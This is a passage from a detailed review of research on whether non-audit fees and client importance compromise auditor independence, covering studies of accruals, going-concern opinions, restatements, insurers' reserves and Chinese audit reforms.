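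One of their tests used analysts' forecasts. Managers have a strong reason to adjust the figures when their company is about to miss the forecast by a cent a share, so an unusual number of results that exactly meet the forecast or beat it by a cent suggests that they are doing so. Companies with high non-audit fees had more of these results and fewer narrow misses. Nelson told MIT Sloan Management Review that moving from the lowest quarter of fee ratios to the highest raised a representative company's chance of just meeting or beating the forecast by 8%. Companies with high fee ratios also had larger discretionary accruals. In a third test, the researchers found no link between fee ratios and small increases on the previous year's earnings.

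Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, repeated the work and got different results after adjusting accruals for each company's performance. A fast-growing company has large accruals for legitimate reasons and may well need more advice too. In later reviewers' tables, the link between fees and accruals remained after the adjustment for the absolute size of accruals, which counts unexplained reductions and increases in earnings alike. It disappeared for accruals that raise earnings, the kind most people have in mind when they worry about a lenient auditor. The study also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

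Much of the original finding depended on technical choices, but the response to it is also open to question. The accounting scholar Jere Francis observed in 2004 that leading journals seldom publish replications or studies that find no effect, yet had published several that challenged Frankel and colleagues. He suspected that some academics sympathized with the accounting profession, which the original study had upset. The replications may still be right, but counting papers for and against the finding is a poor way to settle the question.

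### What the fee ratio leaves out

All of this rests on the fee ratio, which is a strange way to measure fee dependence. Larcker and Richardson (2003), in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices and Corporate Governance*, point out that a client paying one dollar for the audit and one for other work has the same ratio as a client paying ten million for each. Consider two invented clients of an office that earns $10 million a year:

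| Client | Audit fee | Other fees | Fee ratio | Share of the office's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | $150,000 | 75% | 2% |
| B | $2,400,000 | $600,000 | 20% | 30% |

A researcher using the ratio would treat A as the greater threat to independence, even though losing A would hardly affect the office. If A then negotiates its audit fee down to $25,000, its ratio rises to 86%, although the auditor now has less to lose.

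The ratio may still help identify hurried audits. Client A pays very little for its audit, and a cheap audit may be a hurried one. Frankel and colleagues found that higher audit fees went with fewer signs of managed earnings. This fits the hurried-audit explanation better than fee dependence, since an auditor that loses a client also loses the audit fee. Hurried audits would also explain why Rajgopal and colleagues found that the share of fees spent on the audit was one of the better predictors of accusations against auditors, even though it isn't a good measure of what the auditor stands to lose.

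Larcker and Richardson tested both kinds of measure on the same data, 5,103 annual observations of 3,424 companies for 2000 and 2001. With the fee ratio, they found the same positive link with the absolute size of accruals as Frankel and colleagues. When they measured client importance at the level of the audit firm, dividing each client's fees by the firm's total revenue, the link was negative. Auditors seemed to allow less room for unusual accruals at the clients that paid them most. Chung and Kallapur, who also measured client importance, found no link.

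Larcker and Richardson also used a model that sorts companies into groups and fits a separate line to each, since one line might not describe them all. The positive link with the fee ratio appeared in only one group, which made up about 8.5% of the sample, or some 430 observations. These were mostly small companies with few institutional shareholders and large insider holdings, and Larcker and Richardson concluded that consulting fees do harm where corporate governance is weak.

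That conclusion is uncertain, because the group in which high total fees went with the *smallest* accruals had almost the same profile, with small companies, few institutional shareholders and large insider holdings. Weak governance therefore seems to go with either lenient or strict auditors, depending on the fee measure. A model designed to sort companies into groups with different slopes will also tend to produce such groups, and Larcker and Richardson described the groups only after the model had formed them.

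No client made up more than a tiny share of a national firm's revenue, so this measure of importance mostly follows the client's size. Large companies tend to have smaller accruals relative to their assets, so part of the apparent strictness behind the reversed sign is due to size unless the statistical controls removed all of that difference. Ernst & Young also helped to fund the study, which is awkward for research on whether payment affects judgment but isn't a reason to reject the numbers.

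### Warnings and restatements

Accruals are a noisy measure, so it helps to look at auditors' own decisions. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions in a sample of 1,158 financially distressed American companies. They found no significant link between these opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held when they looked only at unexpected fees and when they allowed for fees and opinions influencing each other.

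Many companies that count as distressed in such studies have only made a loss and do not need a warning. Some researchers therefore study only companies that later went bankrupt, where a missing warning looks more like a mistake, but these samples are very small. In a 2001 study of 49 bankrupt companies, Sharma and Sidhu found that Australian auditors with high non-audit fees gave fewer warnings, but the result was only just statistically significant. Callaghan and colleagues found no such link in a 2009 study of 92 bankrupt American companies.

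Fewer warnings do not necessarily mean worse audits. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors issued fewer warnings as non-audit fees rose, but also made fewer errors about which companies would survive. This doesn't prove that consulting improves an auditor's judgment, because if most warned companies survive, an auditor can reduce its errors by dropping warnings at random. If 15 of 100 warned companies fail, for example, dropping 20 warnings at random would avoid about 17 false alarms but miss about 3 failures, and missed failures are the errors that matter for independence.

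Restatements are the measure that best matched independent signs of bad audits, and here the type of service turned out to be important. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, obtained detailed fees for the years 1995 to 2000, before companies had to publish them. They compared companies that later restated their accounts with similar companies that did not:

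| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements |
|---|---|
| Design of financial information systems | No significant positive link |
| Internal audit | No significant positive link |
| Tax services | Fewer restatements |
| Unspecified other services | Some evidence of more restatements |

Congress had banned the first two services but not tax services. This evidence suggests that the ban did not help prevent restatements, though Congress may have been right to leave tax services alone. The positive link with "unspecified" services is hard to act on because the category does not identify which services to restrict. Kinney and colleagues also found that larger companies accounted for most of the significant results, whereas Larcker and Richardson found evidence of a problem among small ones.

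The result for tax services could mean that a tax adviser's knowledge improves the audit, or that well-run companies like to buy their tax advice from the auditor. Later work gives the first explanation some support. Quick and colleagues describe a study by De Simone and others in which companies that bought tax services from their auditor disclosed fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. De Simone and colleagues traced this to companies having fixed the weaknesses in time, rather than to auditors keeping quiet about them.

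### Pooling the studies

Habib (2012), in *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, combined 42 studies with about 89,200 observations. He converted each study's result into a correlation, using the formula r = t ÷ √(t² + n), where t is the test statistic and n is roughly the number of observations. A positive correlation means higher non-audit fees go with worse reporting. For Frankel and colleagues' test of accruals, t is about 2.6 and n about 2,470, which gives a correlation of 0.05. He then averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight.

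| Measure of reporting quality | Studies | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | 14 | 0.01 | −0.001 to 0.02 |
| Audit opinions, and votes on the auditor | 14 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Conservative accounting | 3 | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.002 |
| Restatements | 3 | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 |
| Reactions of investors and lenders | 8 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| All | 42 | 0.02 | 0.014 to 0.026 |

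The overall correlation of 0.02 is clearly distinguishable from zero because there are so many observations, but it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in reporting quality.

The row for audit opinions is weaker evidence that auditors actually held back than it seems. Three of its 14 studies measured how shareholders voted on keeping the auditor, which reflects how independent the auditor appeared. Without those three, the average using Habib's weights falls from 0.033 to 0.019. Most of what remains comes from one large Australian study by Fargher and Jiang, which Quick and colleagues list as having found no significant link. Removing that study as well leaves 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero.

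When Habib repeated the analysis with total fees instead of the fee ratio, the average over 16 results fell to 0.009 and was no longer significant. Total fees are closer to what an auditor would lose if the client left, so this result counts against fee dependence as the explanation for the association found with the ratio.

The studies' results also vary around the average far more than chance would produce. Differences between the five types of measure explain only about 14% of that variation, and studies using the same measure often contradict each other.

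However, a small correlation does not necessarily mean a small effect, because random error in a measure pulls correlations towards zero. If only a tenth of the variation in discretionary accruals reflected real manipulation, a true correlation of 0.06, which is still modest, would show up as about 0.02, the published figure. The average effect would also be very small if a few audits were seriously compromised and thousands were sound, yet the law is mainly meant to prevent those few compromised audits.

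### Harm in fact and harm in appearance

Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022, separating those that measured actual audit quality from those that measured perceptions of it. Studies of actual quality most often found no significant effect. Of the 19 studies of going-concern opinions in the review's tables, ten found no link to non-audit fees, four found fewer such opinions where those fees were higher, and five had mixed or favourable results. Tax services appear harmless or helpful more often than other consulting does.

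Britain is an exception, as most studies there associate higher non-audit fees with lower quality. Ferguson, Seow and Young found in 2004 that British companies which bought more non-audit services from their auditors had larger discretionary accruals and more restatements, and that regulators or the press were more likely to have questioned their accounting. The correlation with accruals was 0.13, well above Habib's average. Agreement between three different measures is stronger evidence than a result from accruals alone. Nobody has explained why Britain differs, partly because almost every study covers a single country.

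Investors are more consistently suspicious. About two thirds of the 34 studies of perceptions in the review show harm in at least some of their results. Share prices respond less to the earnings of companies with high non-audit fees, and more shareholders vote against the auditor. In *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?* (2006), Francis reached a similar conclusion about 40 years of research. He saw no "smoking gun" connecting these services with failed audits, but thought the damage to the appearance of independence might be more than a problem of perception, because share prices were lower at companies that paid their auditors large non-audit fees.

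There are other explanations for the investors' behaviour. A company that hires many consultants may be in trouble, which would make its shares worth less whoever audited it. A study by Chaney and Philipich, which Quick and colleagues include, also does not fit well with the idea that investors were worried about auditor independence. It found that the shares of Arthur Andersen's clients with high non-audit fees fell no further than those of its other clients when the reputation of Andersen, which had audited Enron, collapsed.

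Brown and colleagues suspect that some price studies understate the reaction instead. If investors had already guessed that a company bought a lot of consulting, the news would not move its share price, so researchers should look only at the part of the fees that investors did not expect. Using a measure designed to isolate that part, they found somewhat stronger evidence that non-audit fees harm the quality of earnings, though the effect may still be small. They nevertheless opposed the ban. They found no sign that one company's choice harmed others, and concluded that investors could penalise a company without further regulation once the fees were public.

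Quick and colleagues call the difference between independence in fact and independence in appearance an expectation gap. They suggest that regulators might reassure the public instead of prohibiting more services, although they accept that prohibitions do calm investors. Their suggestion assumes that the weak results for actual quality are roughly right. But researchers, like investors, cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, and their measures miss most of what an auditor does, so an investor who remains wary after reading this literature is not obviously mistaken.

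### Consulting as a distraction

Non-audit work could reduce audit quality without affecting independence. In *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality*, Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021) looked at how much a local audit office emphasised non-audit services across all its audit clients, rather than how much each client bought. Audit quality was lower in offices that emphasised these services more, even for clients that bought very little. Those clients had little non-audit work to threaten to withdraw, so fee dependence is an unlikely explanation. Partners who spend their time selling and supervising other work may give audits less attention.

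The effect appeared in restatements and in a score that estimates the risk of misstated accounts, but not in discretionary accruals or in whether companies met forecasts. Restatements are the better measure, so this pattern supports the theory more than the reverse would have. There was again no sign of harm from tax services.

An earlier study by Beardsley, Lassila and Omer suggests that the emphasis on other services comes from falling audit fees. They followed 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013 and found that offices turned to other services as their audit fees fell, and that more of their clients then had to restate their accounts, according to Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements*. The period begins after the Sarbanes-Oxley bans, so the bans did not prevent this. The finding also creates a difficulty for the older studies, because if consulting harms all of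 an office's audits about equally, comparing its heavy buyers with its light buyers will show no difference.

### What fee comparisons cannot show

Companies choose how much non-audit work to buy from their auditors, and the reasons for the choice often affect the accounts too. A company that takes over a competitor needs tax advice and new systems, and the takeover also produces large and unusual accruals. In the data, this looks like an auditor being lenient with a good customer. Board members who care about their reputation may buy only the audit. They probably also insist on careful accounts, so companies that buy consulting look worse by comparison even if the consulting has no effect.

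Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan tried to avoid part of this problem by studying the first non-audit fee disclosures required by the SEC, from 1978 to 1980, when auditors were not yet at the centre of a scandal. They found no evidence that non-audit fees damaged the accounts, but companies in those years also chose how much non-audit work to buy, so unmeasured differences between them could still have affected the result.

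A further complication is that the auditor and the client settle fees together. An audit firm might discount the audit to win a consulting contract, which raises the fee ratio, or charge more for auditing a company with complicated accruals, which lowers it. In both cases the fee is partly a result of the thing it is supposed to explain. To deal with this, Antle and colleagues estimated audit fees, non-audit fees and accruals jointly, using 2,443 annual observations of British companies. Higher non-audit fees were associated with smaller abnormal accruals, and a sample of 1,430 American companies gave similar results. Among reviewers, Quick and colleagues count this study as evidence that non-audit services improve quality, while Habib records a positive link with accruals and counts it as evidence of harm. Joint estimates also depend on hard-to-test assumptions about which factors affect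 only one of the three quantities.

Most of these studies also fit a straight line to the relationship between fees and reporting quality. Brown and colleagues suggest that a little consulting may improve an audit by giving the auditor useful knowledge, while a lot of it creates dependence. Reporting quality would then rise and later fall as fees increased, and a straight line fitted to that pattern could show no relationship. The fee categories may also be unreliable. After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies had to report their 2002 fees a second time under new and vaguer headings, just as large non-audit fees had become embarrassing. The Cato Institute's *Can fee disclosure be trusted* explains that this gave companies the opportunity and a reason to move payments between headings.

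A change in the rules offers a better test because it alters what companies buy for reasons unrelated to each company's accounts. Lennox studied American companies that cut back on tax services from their auditors after regulators tightened the rules, and he found no change in misstatements. His study is about as close to an experiment as this literature gets, but it covers the type of service that already looked least harmful. The same comparison is much harder to interpret for the services that Congress banned, because the Act that banned them also gave auditors a new inspector and put audit committees in charge of hiring auditors.

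## Studies of large clients in local audit offices

An auditor who loses a client loses audit fees as well as consulting fees, so a more direct test of fee dependence compares clients that supply much of a local office's income with clients that supply little. Reynolds and Francis made the first such comparison and found that auditors were stricter with important clients, the opposite of what regulators feared. Later researchers repeated the test with actual fees and got mixed results, but most often they found no difference.

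### The 1996 comparison

In September 2000, Francis sent the SEC a working paper with the results while it was considering limits on consulting. His covering letter described auditors as "tougher" on the larger clients in their offices and argued that dependence on fees did not make them lenient. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms in the study. Reynolds and Francis drew the same conclusions in the version that the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* published.

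Reynolds and Francis identified each company's audit office from the letterhead of the audit report. In their sample, 499 offices audited the fiscal 1996 accounts of 6,747 companies, and each office had between 1 and 139 listed clients. The test of going-concern opinions covered 2,439 struggling companies, of which 224 received a warning. Reynolds and Francis estimated how the odds of a warning varied with the client's influence, their term for client importance. The estimate adjusts for bankruptcy risk, past losses, changes in debt, company size and any warning the year before. It also adjusts for whether the company sold assets or raised money in the following year, because they assumed the auditor already knew of such plans.

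The coefficient on influence was 1.18, so the odds of a warning are e^(1.18 × 0.27) = 1.4 times as high for a client with an influence of 30% as for one at the median of 3%. A company with a 9% chance of a warning at the median would have a 12% chance at 30%. The estimate is imprecise, with a p-value of 0.06 and a 95% confidence interval that runs from practically no effect to odds 1.9 times as high. Also, 44% of the companies with warnings had received one the year before, and repeating a warning is probably a weaker test of independence than issuing the first.

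The result for accruals is statistically much firmer. Among the 4,952 companies with enough data, the coefficient was −0.0386. The same move from 3% to 30% lowers discretionary accruals, ignoring their sign, by 0.0386 × 0.27 = 0.0104, or about one cent per dollar of assets, compared with an average of 8.7 cents. Few clients differ by that much, however. Among the struggling companies with clean opinions, the middle half had an influence between 2% and 7%, and a difference of five percentage points lowers accruals by only a fifth of a cent. Company size matters more. In the same model, a company with ten times the sales has accruals 2.3 cents smaller.

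Reynolds and Francis also looked separately at accruals that raised earnings and accruals that lowered them, and found that both were smaller at influential clients. They concluded that auditors had restrained these clients in both directions. But investors mostly sue over overstated earnings, so an auditor that fears lawsuits has less reason to restrain a client that understates them. Steadier businesses would also have smaller accruals in both directions, regardless of the auditor.

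### What the measure of influence captures

The measure of influence uses the logarithm of sales in place of fees:

Influence = log of the client's sales ÷ sum of the logs of sales of all the office's listed clients

Take an office with one client that sells $10 billion a year and nine that sell $10 million each. With sales in thousands of dollars, as in the paper, the natural logarithms are 16.1 and 9.2. The large client's influence is 16.1 ÷ (16.1 + 9 × 9.2) = 16%, although it accounts for 99% of the office's audited sales. The table compares it with small clients in several offices:

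| Client's sales | Other clients in the office | Influence | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Nine with $10 million each | 16% | 99% |
| $10 million | One with $10 billion, eight with $10 million each | 9% | 0.1% |
| $10 million | Two with $10 million each | 33% | 33% |
| $10 million | 49 with $10 million each | 2% | 2% |

By this measure, a small company in a three-client office has twice the influence of a very large company that dominates a ten-client office. Taking logarithms shrinks the differences in sales so much that a client's influence is close to one divided by the number of clients in the office. The measure also depends on the unit of currency. The very large company's influence would be 14% with sales in dollars and 31% in millions of dollars, whereas a true share would be the same in any unit.

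The paper defends the measure by arguing that logged sales correlate highly with audit fees. But logged sales track the *logarithm* of the fee, and a ratio of logarithms is not a share of fees. If fees were proportional to the square root of sales, for example, the $10 billion client would pay about 32 times as much as each small client and supply 78% of the office's fees.

Reynolds and Francis concede in a footnote that leaving out private clients distorts the measure most in small offices, and that several offices may share the audit of a large company. To check whether extreme offices drove the results, they dropped those with fewer than three listed clients and those with 100 or more, and the results held. Among the remaining offices, though, influence still ranges from about 33% to 1%, depending mostly on the number of clients. The correlation between influence and company size was only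 0.10 among the struggling companies, which is also to be expected if the measure mainly reflects how many clients an office has.

A more cautious reading is that, in 1996, companies audited by small Big Five offices received somewhat more warnings and had smaller unexplained accruals than similar companies audited by large offices. This still bears somewhat on fee dependence, because the average client of a small office supplies a larger share of that office's income. But the test can hardly detect special treatment of a client that dominates its office, and small offices may differ from large ones in other ways. They may, for instance, audit fewer young technology companies, whose accruals tend to be erratic. Reynolds and Francis adjusted for industry, but they used broad categories that grouped steelworks with computer makers.

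### Do larger offices do better audits?

Studies designed to measure the effect of office size found the reverse. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality and Audit Pricing*, examined 19,499 annual observations of American companies from 2000 to 2005, covering 963 offices of 387 audit firms. Clients of larger offices had smaller abnormal accruals, even after the study adjusted for whether the audit firm was one of the largest and whether the office led its city in the client's industry. Larger offices also charged more.

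Office size has a small effect on accruals for most offices. Choi and colleagues divided each office's number of clients by the largest number in the sample, to scale office size from 0 to 1, and estimated a coefficient of −0.0193. Moving from the smallest office to the largest, which had 358 clients, therefore lowers accruals by 1.9 cents per dollar of assets, compared with average accruals of about 10 cents. Moving from 3 clients to 33 lowers them by less than a fifth of a cent. According to Reynolds and Francis's estimate, the same move would raise them by about a cent.

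The two estimates can both be right, because their measures weigh offices differently. The reciprocal of the number of clients falls from 100% for an office with one client to 50% for an office with two, but only from 1% to 0.5% between offices with 100 and 200 clients. The 1996 result therefore depends mainly on differences among very small offices, and the result for 2000 to 2005 mainly on the very large ones. Accruals could be small in very small offices, larger in medium-sized ones and small again in very large ones. The periods and accrual models also differ, and the later sample includes many small audit firms.

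A doctoral thesis at the University of Missouri, *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, is harder to reconcile with the 1996 finding because it also covers going-concern opinions. It used 6,568 annual observations from 2003 to 2005, covering 285 offices of the four largest firms. Larger offices issued more going-concern warnings, and their clients had smaller abnormal accruals and were less likely to narrowly meet earnings targets. *Office size of big 4 auditors and client restatements* extended the comparison to restatements, the measure that best matched accusations of bad audits, and found fewer among clients of larger offices.

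Choi and colleagues relate their result to DeAngelo's theory, since a large office depends less on any one client. The thesis adjusted for each client's size relative to its office and still found that larger offices did better, which is a reason to doubt that lower dependence is the whole explanation. Staff who audit many listed companies also learn from one engagement what to look for in the next, and this could improve audits even if auditors in small offices never gave in to clients.

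Large offices may also have safer clients. *Does office size matter in client acceptance decisions?* (Hsieh, Lin and Chang, 2022) found that from 2003 to 2012 the large offices of the four biggest firms were less likely to take on companies with high audit risk. This tendency was strongest between 2003 and 2007, when new rules on internal controls had created more work than auditors could easily handle, and weakened afterwards, when offices had spare capacity. Safer clients would help explain the smaller accruals and fewer restatements, but not the more frequent warnings, which careful client selection should reduce.

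### Tests with actual fees

Australian companies published their audit fees long before American ones did. In *Auditor independence and fee dependence*, Craswell, Stokes and Laughton (2002) used these fees to calculate each client's share of the income of both the national audit firm and the local office. Clients that provided a larger share of either income were no less likely to receive a qualified opinion, in which the auditor objects to something in the accounts. Australian professional guidance suggested that an office should get at most about 15% of its fees from one client. If offices mostly followed it, the sample would contain few cases in which the theory predicts a strong temptation to favor the client.

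From 2001, American researchers could use actual fees. Chung and Kallapur (2003), in *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, divided the fees of 1,871 Big Five clients by the audit firm's American revenue and, separately, by an estimate of the local office's revenue. They found no significant link between either ratio and abnormal accruals. They also found no significant link where they thought one most likely, such as at clients with strong incentives to manage earnings, weak corporate governance or less expert auditors.

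*Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?* (Li, 2009) is the closest successor to the 1996 study of warnings. Li measured each struggling company's share of the fees that its audit office earned from listed clients. In 2001, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that share had no significant link with going-concern opinions. In 2003, the first full year after the Act, companies with a larger share were more likely to receive one. These results seemed to confirm Reynolds and Francis with a much better measure, and to suggest that the Act had made auditors stricter.

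The pattern did not last. Zhang (2011), in *Three Essays in Audit Quality*, reproduced both results with Li's own data and extended the test to 2007. After 2003, the link was significant only in 2006, and only for one of two measures of importance. With more control variables, including bankruptcy risk and company age, Zhang found no significant link in 2003 either. Kao, Li and Zhang (2014), in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to ...*, followed the companies to 2011 and found little association after 2003. They attribute the earlier strictness to intense public scrutiny of auditors around the time of the Act. Zhang (2011) notes that auditors in Australia, where the Act did not directly apply, also issued more warnings to struggling companies in 2003 but not in 2004 or 2005.

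Some of the later null results are weak evidence because going-concern opinions are rare. Zhang's main sample had 2,837 annual observations but only 100 first-time warnings, 38 of them before the Act. By a rough calculation, 38 warnings give a standard error of at least 1.4 for the coefficient on a client's share of fees. An effect as large as the 1.18 that Reynolds and Francis reported would usually go undetected in such a sample, as would leniency of the same size. The median client supplied only about 1% of its office's fees, so the sample contains few clients with a dominant share.

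Zhang found clearer evidence of leniency outside the largest firms. Before the Act, clients that supplied a larger share of a smaller firm's fees had larger abnormal accruals, and this relationship was stronger among the smallest firms than among medium-sized ones. The relationship disappeared after the Act. The four largest firms showed no such leniency in either period. This fits the theory fairly well, since a small firm has fewer other clients to lose and less wealth for a court to take. Zhang attributes the change to the greater legal exposure the Act created, but the Act changed so much else that legal exposure may not be the reason.

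Lim (2016), in *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions*, challenged the original study most directly, repeating it with more recent American data, actual fees and a newer accrual model. This time, higher-paying clients of the Big Five had *larger* discretionary accruals and were neither more nor less likely to receive a going-concern opinion. By contrast, Hossain, Coulton and Wang (2023), in *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels*, found that clients that supplied more of an individual partner's audit fees received more going-concern opinions and had smaller discretionary accruals.

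As a measure of client importance, actual fees have a drawback that sales do not, because auditors charge more for difficult clients. A company close to bankruptcy takes extra work in the same year that it may receive a warning, so its trouble raises its share of the office's fees. This would make auditors look strict in a study of warnings but lenient in a study of accruals, because companies with large and unusual accruals also take more work. The 2003 result and Lim's result could therefore both arise, at least in part, from auditors charging for their time.

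### Evidence from insurers' reserves

Researchers can avoid both the accrual models and the problem of missing fee data by studying insurers. A property insurer has to estimate what it will eventually pay for accidents that have already happened, and it sets this amount aside as a loss reserve. If it reserves $80 million and the claims end up costing $100 million, it has under-reserved by $20 million and overstated its earlier pre-tax profits by the same amount. Researchers can compare the estimate with what the insurer later pays, so they do not need a model of normal accruals.

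Gaver and Paterson (2007), in *The influence of large clients on office-level auditor oversight*, studied the reserves of 562 insurers in 1993. Financially weak insurers, which have the most reason to mislead readers of their accounts, tended to under-reserve, but they did so less if they were important to the auditor's local office. The result held with several measures of importance, so it does not depend on using a ratio of logarithms.

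This is probably the best evidence that auditors were stricter with important clients. But it covers only one year and one industry, and unlike most companies, insurers have state regulators who monitor whether they can pay claims. An auditor may expect those regulators to uncover an inadequate reserve sooner than investors would uncover a doubtful estimate at a software company.

### Why warnings and accruals may differ

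Among the studies that used actual fees, no American or Australian office-level test of audit opinions found leniency towards important clients. The two findings of leniency, by Lim and Zhang, both concern accruals. Zhang suggests that auditors find it too risky to withhold a deserved warning, whereas a generous estimate may still fall within accounting rules. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after a clean opinion, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, but outsiders seldom learn that an auditor let a company underestimate its bad debts.

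The client's threat to leave is also more credible in a dispute over accruals than in one over a going-concern opinion. Reynolds and Francis describe research finding that companies that changed auditors after a going-concern opinion got no better treatment from their new auditors, but that companies whose old auditors had been conservative about accruals had some success in finding a more accommodating one. Fee dependence should therefore affect negotiations over estimates more than the decision to issue a warning. If so, the many studies that rely on going-concern opinions test for the effect of fee dependence where it is weakest.

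### Explanations for strictness

Reynolds and Francis emphasised lawsuits as the explanation. In the honesty condition described earlier, a possible loss in court can outweigh even a very large client's fees. There is good evidence that auditors respond to legal risk. Congress made it harder to sue auditors in 1995, and auditors then gave struggling companies fewer warnings, according to studies by Geiger and Raghunandan that Zhang describes. *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, 2012) compared 3,107 loss reserves of insurers that each operated in a single state. Some states restrict claims for an auditor's ordinary negligence largely to those who had a contract with it, while others allow claims by outsiders who relied on the accounts. Weak insurers under-reserved less in the states with wider liability.

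None of this establishes that legal risk makes auditors stricter with *important* clients. *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* comes closer, since Chinese auditors went from being lenient with important clients to being strict with them as legal protection for investors improved. The timing of the American results fits this explanation less well. Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were stricter with important clients in 1996, just after Congress had reduced auditors' liability, and Li found no such strictness in 2001.

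Besides having to pay damages, an auditor may also fear harm to its reputation. The temporary strictness of 2003 fits this explanation well, since Arthur Andersen had just collapsed and a second scandal at an important client could have ruined another firm. *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks* (Francis, Mehta and Zhao, 2015) studied how reputation spreads after ordinary changes of auditor. After an office lost a leading company in an industry, its other clients in that industry were 66% more likely to dismiss it in the following year. The firm's other offices lost no additional clients.

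This contagion could work against independence, because an office that loses a prominent client may lose others too. But Francis and colleagues found no contagion when the client left after a going-concern opinion or apparently to find a cheaper and more lenient auditor. An auditor that loses a client by being honest may therefore lose only that client. The evidence is thin, since such cases made up only about a tenth of the auditor changes they studied.

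A simpler possibility is that auditors work harder on important clients. A large fee pays for more hours and more experienced staff, and senior partners are likely to take an interest in an audit that matters to the office. This would make the auditors more likely to discover a problem. As in the earlier example of consulting, that could outweigh a lower chance of reporting it, so an important client could get a stricter audit even though the auditors are less independent of it.

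An important client may also harm the audits of an office's other clients. Francis and colleagues found that when an office gained a leading company in an industry, the earnings quality of its other clients in that industry declined for two years, and that it improved when the office lost such a company. The effect came from the smaller three quarters of offices, where the new client supplied about 31% of audit fees. In the largest quarter, it supplied about 7%, and staff could presumably absorb the extra work. Researchers who compare important clients with the rest of the office could therefore mistake neglect of the rest for strictness towards the important ones.

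Important clients might simply be better run, since large companies tend to have more accountants, stronger internal controls and steadier earnings. Studies that measure importance by actual fees have difficulty separating it statistically from company size, because an office's highest-paying client is usually one of its largest. The 1996 study is less affected by this problem, since its measure of influence was almost unrelated to company size and the accrual results held among both small and large companies. But better management is unlikely to explain why important clients received more warnings, unless the adjustments for financial health were inadequate.

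Finally, auditors may have dropped the important clients that would have put the most pressure on their independence. *Client Influence and Auditor Independence Revisited* found that auditors were more likely to resign from a risky client if it was influential in their office. This held for audit firms outside the largest group, for smaller offices and for auditors who did not specialise in the client's industry. The paper suggests that auditors with weak internal safeguards resign because they do not trust themselves to withstand the pressure.

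Resignations of this kind would leave an office with safer important clients, whose accruals would be smaller even if the auditor treated every client alike. Fewer of these clients would need a warning, so resignations cannot explain the extra warnings in 1996 or 2003. An auditor that resigns gives up the fee, which is in one sense the most independent thing it can do, but investors may gain little if the company then finds a more accommodating auditor.

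## Studies of weak courts, individual partners and future fees

If the fear of lawsuits makes American auditors strict with important clients, auditors should be more lenient with such clients where investors seldom sue. Researchers have tested this in China, Norway and elsewhere. In some of these countries the audit partner's name is public, so researchers could also measure how much a client matters to the partner who makes the decision.

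### China before and after 2001

*Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, published by Chen, Sun and Wu in 2010, fits the lawsuit explanation best. From 1995 to 2000, individual auditors were less likely to give a modified opinion (any audit report other than the standard clean one) to clients that mattered more to them. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes in favour of investors, they were more likely to give these clients a modified opinion. An analysis of regulators' penalties against auditors supported both findings.

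A change of sign is more informative than a single positive or negative result. If the link arose only because important clients were better run, they should have received fewer modified opinions in both periods. DeAngelo's theory alone does not explain the change either. A positive link between client importance and modified opinions requires a cost that grows faster than the client's fees, such as the damages in the earlier lawsuit example or a regulator's penalty for a prominent failure.

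In China, that cost came mainly from regulators. Chan and Wu (2009), in *Aggregate Quasi Rents and Auditor Independence*, report that the securities regulator sanctioned audit firms 29 times and individual accountants 71 times between 1993 and 2003. In 1998 it revoked the licences of two firms after failed audits, and both permanently lost all their listed clients. In 2000 it only opened an investigation into a third firm, but other clients quickly dismissed that firm. However, both revocations came before 2000, in a period when auditors still seemed lenient with important clients. Either the threat took time to have an effect or something else changed as well.

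Audit firms in China grew larger. At the end of 1999, 106 firms were licensed to audit listed companies, and they averaged fewer than ten listed clients each. In 2000 the government raised the number of specially qualified accountants a licensed firm needed from 8 to 20. Merging was the quickest way for a small firm to keep its licence, and by 2006 only 72 licensed firms were left.

Chan and Wu used these mergers to test the collateral argument. Some licensed firms merged with each other and combined their listed clients, while others merged with unlicensed firms, which had no listed clients. Both kinds of merger made the firm larger, but only mergers between licensed firms added much to the income that a scandal would put at risk, because regulators and the public watch the audits of listed companies most closely.

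In the earlier illustration, an auditor needs more than ten other equal clients before honesty is more profitable than leniency. The theory therefore predicts that leniency is more profitable for a firm with ten listed clients, which has only nine others to lose if it is lenient to one. If the firm merges with a similar one, it has 19 others to lose, and honesty becomes more profitable. If it merges with an unlicensed firm, it still has nine, so leniency remains more profitable.

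As predicted, auditors issued more modified opinions after mergers between licensed firms, and the increase was larger where the merger brought in more listed business. The rate did not change significantly after mergers with unlicensed firms. Chan and Wu compared the same firms shortly before and after a merger, so greater skill is unlikely to explain the increase. But the firms chose their merger partners, and regulators may have watched a large new firm more closely.

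This is some of the most direct support for DeAngelo's second paper. It also complicates the comparison of periods, because part of the change after 2001 may have come from larger audit firms rather than better law. Mergers could explain why leniency faded, but not why auditors became stricter with their most important clients than with the rest.

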